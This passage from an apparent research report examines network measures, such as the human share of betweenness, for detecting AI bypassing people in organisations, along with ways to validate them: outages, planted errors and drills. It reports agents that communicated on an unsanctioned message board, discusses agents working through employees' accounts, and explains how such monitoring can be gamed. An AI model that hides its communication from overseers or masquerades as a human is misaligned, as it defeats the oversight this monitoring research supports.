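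Their second check used S&P Capital IQ, a commercial database. The two sources had 493 company websites in common. Among these companies, the reconstruction contained 1,692 supply links and the database 3,031, but only 380 appeared in both. This is 2.3 times the overlap that a configuration model predicts, so the agreement is not just a result of large firms having many links. Still, the database lacked 78% of the reconstructed links, and the reconstruction lacked 87% of the database's. If the two sources had found links independently, these figures would imply about 13,500 links among the companies, three times as many as both sources found together. (This is a rough estimate, because prominent links are more likely to appear in both, and some of the reconstructed links are wrong.)

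The reconstructed links, added up by country, matched official trade figures reasonably well (correlation 0.64). A network can therefore look right in total while most of its individual links are missing. This matters for betweenness because one missing link can reroute many shortest paths. Direct evidence of a link is still better than an estimate based on each firm's totals, because estimating links this way can erase the signal an analyst is looking for, as it did for Dutch banks.

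Nvidia's betweenness in the network rose steeply from 2022, when demand for AI chips surged. This is evidence that the industry increasingly runs through one company, but the nodes are all firms, so it doesn't show whether AI agents conduct any of the trade.

A network can appear to grow when its records become more complete. Köse and colleagues' network had about 500 firms in 2015 and nearly 820 in 2024, but they attribute the small early numbers to gaps in the web archive and left the first two years out of their analysis. Anyone who monitors AI could be misled in the same way, because a company that starts to log its AI agents will see the number of AI nodes jump even if the agents have been at work for a year.

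### Privacy, access and unlogged channels

A log that shows who passes work to whom also shows how much each employee does. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that Dutch privacy law in 2005 did not restrict logs that nobody could trace to individuals. If a log was traceable, employees had to know that their employer was logging their work and using the log to monitor their performance. They provide software that replaces names with random ones, which leaves every network measure unchanged as long as the log still shows which names belong to people and which to AI systems. In a small office, however, colleagues could probably still recognise the only person who links two teams by their position in the network.

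Requests to an AI assistant are more sensitive than message metadata, since people may ask about their health or their manager. The most informative analyses would combine several such records. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Event Logs to Governed Action* that methods for learning from data without exposing it are developing separately from new standards for event logs. In the meantime, a bank could calculate the human share of its handovers itself and publish only the monthly figure. Outsiders would have to trust the bank's choice of nodes, windows and weights, unless an auditor could repeat the calculation.

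Conversations in a corridor leave no record that an employer could share, so a network built from messages understates how much people deal with each other. Private chatbot accounts are also missing from the employer's records, which makes the network understate AI's role. When an employee asks a chatbot on their own phone for advice they used to get from a colleague, the records show a weaker edge between the two colleagues but no edge to the chatbot that would explain the change. Such a chatbot usually can't read the company's files, so it is unlikely to carry news between colleagues. It can still influence everyone who consults it, and if many employees use the same one, the company's network will omit one of its most influential nodes.

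AI agents can have unlogged channels too. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. A network built from the intended connections would have had no edges between them. Companies can reduce this risk by recording traffic outside the agents, for example at the gateway the agents use to reach other systems. According to Wang and colleagues, such records capture activity that the agents' own logs miss but contain less context, so an analyst still has to work out which agent did what.

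## Testing whether the measures detect what they claim to

Suppose a ministry calculates that the human share of betweenness in its approval network has fallen from 90% to 60% in a year. The figure may be wrong because the log is incomplete or some AI agents are recorded as people. It may be correct but have little to do with how much people influence the ministry's decisions. Or it may be correct and relevant but come too late, after the staff have forgotten how to do the work. These are problems of reliability, validity and timing, and a measure can do well on one and badly on another. Most of the research so far concerns reliability.

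### Missing people and missing messages

*Empiricism and Theorizing in Epidemiology and Social Network Analysis* points out that nobody has a fully known real network to check an incomplete one against. Researchers therefore take a network that they treat as complete, introduce errors, and see how much the results change. *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt, 2006) did this by adding or removing nodes and edges at random in random networks. The accuracy of the centrality scores fell smoothly as the errors increased, so an analyst could in principle attach a margin of error to each score. The measures compared responded to errors in much the same way.

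In real networks the choice of measure matters more. In 2003, Costenbader and Valente tested how random sampling affects 11 centrality measures, using 59 real networks. Shvydun (2025), in *Centrality in complex networks under incomplete data*, ran a similar test with 16 measures on 113 networks, removing or adding up to 30% of the edges. Degree held up best when edges were missing. With 30% of them gone, its average rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.78, so nearly nine in ten pairs of nodes kept their order. Most versions of betweenness were among the measures that changed most. Errors of up to 30% in the edge weights had little effect on most of the measures tested, though these did not include betweenness. Most of the networks had fewer than 100 nodes, and 44% recorded which film characters appear together, so the figures may not carry over to a large company.

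Segarra and Ribeiro (2014), in *Stability and Continuity of Centrality Measures in Weighted Graphs*, proved that betweenness can jump when an edge weight changes only slightly, while degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality cannot. In the invented office, betweenness jumps when the edges to the assistant become slightly heavier than the edges between colleagues. Segarra and Ribeiro also propose a stable version of betweenness that keeps the same idea.

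An analyst who sees only part of a network makes larger errors. Ozsoylev, Walden and colleagues (2013), in *Investor Networks in the Stock Market*, linked investors on the Istanbul Stock Exchange who bought or sold the same share at about the same time. In simulations, they kept only a third of the investors, which left about a tenth of the links because both ends of a link have to be in the sample. Investors' centrality in this partial network had a correlation of about 0.5 with their true centrality, so the partial scores accounted for only a quarter of the variation in the true ones. A company that can see its own messages but not those of its suppliers and customers may be in a similar position.

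These tests mostly check whether individual nodes keep their rank. The human share adds up the scores of many nodes, so random errors partly cancel out. But a single important node can still change the share a lot, and *Intersectoral collaboration at a decentralized level*, a study of child welfare networks, notes that most measures are least accurate when the missing nodes are central. Stage 2 of the office, in which everyone has the assistant and still talks to colleagues, shows how large the error can be.

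| Node missing from the record | Human share of betweenness |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A, who deals only with teammates and the assistant | 23% |
| D, who links the two teams | 0% |
| The assistant | 100% |

AI systems are often both the most central nodes and the most likely to be missing from a company's logs. *Constructing, conducting and interpreting animal social network analysis* suggests that biased sampling may be a bigger problem than missing individuals. More data of the same kind would not help, because a log that never includes the assistant gives 100% however many months it covers.

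*Influence of measurement errors on networks* (Martin and Niemeyer, 2019) proposes a way to estimate how robust a measure is in the network an analyst has, though robustness is harder to estimate in small or sparse networks. A rough check is to recalculate the measure many times, each time leaving out a different random tenth of the records. If the human share varies by ten percentage points across these runs, a fall of five points is weak evidence of a real change.

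### AI accounts labelled as people

If *h* is the true human share of messages and *m* is the fraction of AI activity that the log attributes to people, the recorded human share is *h* + *m*(1 − *h*). The formula also works for betweenness when AI accounts are mislabeled as human, because relabeling an account does not change any paths.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True human share | 90% | 60% |
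| Recorded share if the log attributes half of AI activity to people | 95% | 80% |
| Recorded share if it attributes 20% before and 80% after | 92% | 92% |

A constant error halves the measured decline in this case, but a growing error can hide it completely. The error could well grow if employees start letting agents work through their accounts.

An analyst who knows *m* can correct the recorded share, *r*, by calculating (*r* − *m*) / (1 − *m*). To estimate *m*, someone has to check a random sample of supposedly human activity by hand. When *m* is high, small errors in the estimate have large effects on the corrected share. In the last row of the table, the correct *m* of 80% gives a true share of 60%, but an estimate of 78% gives 64% and an estimate of 82% gives 56%.

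Orosz (2026), in *The Pulse*, reports that Claude Code and GitHub Copilot automatically add their names to the code changes they help make. Quispe (2026), in *Coding Beyond Your Training*, used this label to date when each of 5,838 developers adopted Claude Code. This is better than guessing from behaviour, but the label depends on which tool is used and how it is set up. A team that switches to an unlabelled tool will appear to have stopped using AI, and a developer who has used such a tool for a year will be missed entirely.

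### False alarms among a thousand departments

Even a fairly accurate measure can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a government monitors 1,000 departments, and AI has bypassed people in 20 of them. The measure flags 80% of the bypassed departments (its sensitivity) and 10% of the others (its false-positive rate). It therefore flags 16 departments correctly and 98 by mistake. Only 14% of the 114 alarms are correct, and the measure misses four bypassed departments.

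For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6%. Frequent monitoring makes the problem worse. If the measure runs every month and false alarms are independent across months, about 700 of the 980 sound departments will have at least one false alarm within a year.

The same measure's alarms are more often correct when more departments are bypassed. With 200 bypassed departments, it would correctly flag 160 of them and mistakenly flag 80 others, so two-thirds of the alarms would be real. The alarms are therefore least reliable early on, when there is most time to act.

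Some false alarms have ordinary causes. A new ticketing system that forwards every request from its own account adds a busy machine node that makes no decisions. Growth can also cause a false alarm. Suppose the office in stage 2 adds a third team of four that works like the other two, with the same assistant and a single edge to the second team. The human share of betweenness falls from 20% to 13%, although nobody has changed their habits, because the number of pairs in different teams rises faster than the number that a person can connect.

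Reorganisation is harder to rule out as a cause because it often accompanies AI adoption. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) combined surveys on AI chatbot use with Danish employment records in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out effects of more than 2% on earnings or recorded hours, but employers had reorganised tasks and created new ones. If a department adopts AI and reorganises its work in the same month, its network will change, but an analyst can't tell from the network alone how much of the change is due to AI. The analyst could compare the department with others that reorganised without AI, if any remain.

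A flag is therefore best treated as a reason to look more closely, and with 114 departments a round, each closer look has to take little work.

### Switching the AI off

Even an accurate network shows only who dealt with whom. Researchers can test whether an AI system affects what happens by comparing periods when it is working with periods when it is not. Unplanned outages are useful for this because users did not choose them.

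ClueBot NG, a program that undoes vandalism on the English Wikipedia, broke down four times in the first half of 2011. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) treated these breakdowns as natural experiments. While the bot was down, edits that were undone stayed up almost twice as long. Fewer of the edits made in those periods were undone at first, but others eventually did the bot's work. According to Geiger's summary of the paper (2013), each breakdown lasted from days to weeks, and the study separately tracked bots, people using software tools, and people working unaided.

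The bot's influence therefore depends on the outcome measured. The bot greatly affected how long readers saw vandalism, but apparently had little effect on which edits survived in the end. A count of who undid what would have shown a very active bot in either case, and could not have shown that others could replace it.

ChatGPT outages provide similar tests in financial markets. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading in US shares fell significantly when the service was down. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* describes the study, which used eight outages during trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level, but it did not drop markedly until about 30 minutes after an outage began. This suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to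 digest information rather than to place orders. The fall was steeper for companies that had just published news.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (He, 2026) used 21 outages from 2023 and 2024 to study small investors. It compared trading in each share during an outage with trading in the same share at the same time of day on the five previous trading days, which controls for differences between companies and normal variation over the trading day. Small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during the outages. The result held when days with company news or major economic announcements were excluded, and a placebo test found no significant effect.

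He also measured how closely prices moved together. A single common pattern explained 17.0% of the variation in five-minute returns across the market when ChatGPT was available and 11.4% when it was not. If this is right, ChatGPT made share prices move together more closely. Investors still traded for themselves through their own accounts, so a network of trades would show the same human share with and without ChatGPT. A network inferred from prices that move together would look more tightly connected when ChatGPT was available. Interventions can therefore detect influence that a network omits or misrepresents.

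WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) reports a more direct sign of influence. Soon after ChatGPT's release, small investors' trades began to match the sentiment AI found in the information studied, and the match faded during outages. The studies disagree on whether this influence is harmful. Cheng and colleagues found that AI-assisted trading made share prices more informative in the long run, while He concludes that it led small investors to overreact together.

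None of these market studies could identify which investors were using ChatGPT, and some may have switched to another assistant. He notes that this would make the estimates too low. The problem is probably bigger now that people have several good assistants to choose from. Short outages also can't show what people would do if the AI remained unavailable.

### Do people reconnect?

Some researchers have taken AI away from people for longer. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Software blocked more than thirty assistants, which prevented most switching to other assistants. More than four-fifths of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity.

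Those who went without AI for two weeks dealt with more people in person than the one-day group and were less lonely, though the differences were small (0.18 and 0.10 standard deviations). The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, so a one-day outage would have missed much of it. Working time did not change significantly. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of the two-week group volunteered that they had turned to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI, while 42% reported little or no change.

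The results also suggest that time spent with AI, a natural weight for the edges between people and AI, may be a poor guide to how much AI has displaced. Loneliness fell more among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but the size of the fall was unrelated to how much time they spent on it each day. This evidence is limited because loneliness is only loosely related to influence, and participants described their own contacts and knew which group they were in.

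People who lose access to AI at work may not turn to each other instead. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users in South Korea to work for four days without language models and keep a diary. Participants found asking colleagues burdensome, and one feared looking like someone who asks others for what a quick search would find. The lack of AI pushed participants to ask people anyway, and two found this more helpful. But some put tasks off until the study ended, and some accepted lower standards, for example by sending a professor an email in unpolished English.

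Ten people are too few to show how common each response is, but the diaries suggest that during an outage an organisation should record postponed work and the quality of finished work, as well as new messages between colleagues. Checking only whether the work got done would miss the drop in quality.

None of these studies checked whether a network measure predicted the effect of taking the AI away. An organisation could test this by calculating each department's human share before removing the AI, then seeing whether departments with a low share cope worse without it.

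### Changing what the AI reads and writes

An organisation can test this without waiting for a failure, and it can learn more by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the office copies its assistant, removes D's notes from the shared folder, and asks the copy last week's questions again. If many answers change, D still influences colleagues through the assistant, even if nobody writes to D any more. If none change, D's notes no longer reach anyone that way. This would distinguish an assistant that passes on what colleagues know from one that never updates, which the message log and λ2 cannot do. The test doesn't disturb anyone's work, but the office would have to ask each question several times because answers can also vary by chance.

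Planted errors test whether a person is reviewing what the AI produced. If a bank alters some of the AI system's recommendations so that they are clearly wrong, a loan reviewer who reads every file should catch most of them, and one who has stopped reading will catch none. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the reviewer's catch rate. At 95% confidence, a reviewer who misses all 20 planted errors could still have a true catch rate of up to 14%, while one who misses all 60 has a rate below 5%.

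The bank has to intercept altered files before any money moves, and it should tell reviewers that it runs such tests, but not when. This may make reviewers more careful, which is welcome, but the catch rate would then be higher than without tests. The errors must also resemble real ones. Anyone who reads the file would notice a loan of ten million to a student, so testing whether reviewers exercise judgement takes a subtler error, such as a slightly overstated income.

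An organisation can test for agenda control by changing an AI system's output without introducing errors. Suppose the system prepares shortlists for a purchasing committee, and two suppliers are equally suitable. The organisation can randomise which one the system lists first. If the committee picks a supplier 60% of the time when it is listed first and 40% when it is listed second, the order alone decides a fifth of the choices. About a hundred decisions with each order would be enough to tell this effect from chance.

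The reverse experiment removes people and looks for a change in the outcome. *Retail Trader Sophistication and Stock Market Quality* (Eaton, Green and colleagues, 2021) uses outages at Robinhood, a broker for inexperienced investors, and at traditional brokers to study how small investors affect the market. Such outages test human influence more directly than AI outages do. If the outcome is the same with or without a group of people, that group has little influence on it, even if it looks central.

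### A validation plan

No single test covers reliability, validity and timing, so a reasonable plan would begin with cheap tests and move on to slower ones.

Testing could start with a simulation, where the researchers know which departments have AI agents bypassing people. They might generate 1,000 departments, let AI agents bypass people in 20 of them, reorganise or enlarge some of the others, then delete a tenth of the records and mislabel some of the agents. A measure that cannot find the 20 is unlikely to find such departments in a real government. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that a measure works, because the researchers also choose how the simulated people behave. If these people all average their neighbours' opinions, λ2 will predict how fast they agree because the simulation is built on the same assumption as the measure. Some of the simulated departments should therefore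 contain stubborn agents and people who approve whatever they receive.

The second stage would replay past cases of automation, such as the arrival of computers in currency trading or of bots on Wikipedia. At each date, the analyst would calculate the measure from earlier data only and record whether it raises an alarm. Ozsoylev and colleagues did something similar for investors. They calculated each investor's centrality from the first six months of 2005 and found that it was related to profits and early trading on news in the following six months. They also repeated their tests without institutional investors, in case professional skill explained the results.

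A replay needs an outcome that is separate from the network and close to influence. Activity may be a poor substitute, although logs record a lot of it, because a measure that predicts how much people or machines do may be much worse at predicting the results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which uses data on more than 100,000 developers, found that three generations of AI tools together raised the number of code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

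Third, organisations about to introduce AI could do so in stages. Suppose 40 departments get an agent in four groups of ten, in random order. The first group can be compared with the 30 still waiting, then the second with the remaining 20. Departments that already have the agent make a poor comparison group because their human share may still be falling, which would make the effect on newcomers look too small. Quispe avoids this error by comparing adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted Claude Code. But the developers in both groups chose when to start, which leaves some doubt about the comparison that a random order removes.

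A staged rollout shows whether AI changes the measure. To test whether the measure tracks influence, the organisation would also have to plant errors in each department before and after deploying the agent, and check whether the catch rate falls in the departments where the human share falls.

Rollouts could also test how early a measure gives warning, if the organisation regularly switches the agent off as a drill. Suppose a department's staff need two hours to restore the work in the first quarter, three in the second and eight in the third, and fail to restore it within a day in the fourth. The failed drill gives the loss of capacity a date, which gradual disempowerment otherwise lacks. A measure that signalled a problem in the second quarter would have given six months' warning. The drills may also help staff keep their skills, which is good for the department but makes the test less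 like ordinary conditions.

Finally, the researchers should publish their measure, time window, edge weights and threshold before they see the results. There are hundreds of centrality measures, and someone who tries 20 independent ones, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that appears to work. Zhao and colleagues, for example, registered their main hypotheses in advance and used a stricter test for the other outcomes.

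Even a well-run validation would leave wide margins of error. If 20 departments are truly bypassed and a measure detects 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Several governments or companies would have to pool their results to narrow that range.

### When the measure becomes a target

People behave differently once a figure affects their budget or reputation. Suppose a regulator requires banks to keep the human share of betweenness in loan approvals at 50% or more. The bank in the loan example with two AI agents has a human share of 30%. It could raise the share to 50% by hiring someone to forward files from the first agent to the second, even though the new employee would have no effect on any loan. It could also let its agents use employees' accounts, which would bring the share to 100% at no cost.

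Using several measures makes gaming harder only if the measures are unlike one another. Degree, betweenness and eigenvector centrality calculated from the same log offer little protection, because a false label distorts all three. Borgatti and colleagues also found that centrality measures respond to errors in similar ways. The human share, the catch rate for planted errors and the result of a drill have much less in common. The employee who forwards files improves the human share but would catch no planted errors and would be no help if the agents failed. To do well on all three, the bank would need people who read the files and could take over the work, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

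Using several measures also requires a rule for combining them, and the choice of rule greatly affects the results. The table uses the same 1,000 departments as before, of which 20 are bypassed. It assumes that each measure has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
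|---|---|---|---|
| One measure alone | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| Any of three measures | 20 | 266 | 7% |
| At least two of three | 18 | 27 | 40% |
| All three | 10 | 1 | 91% |

Requiring two of the three measures finds more real cases than using one and raises far fewer false alarms. But it also lets a bank neglect one measure as long as it does well on the other two. The advantage depends on the errors being independent. If all three measures came from one log and always erred together, every row would be the same as the first.

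A bank that runs its own planted-error tests and drills can also manipulate them, by planting obvious mistakes and announcing the drills a week ahead. An outside auditor could choose the cases and dates, but would need access to the bank's live systems, which is much more than most regulators ask for today.
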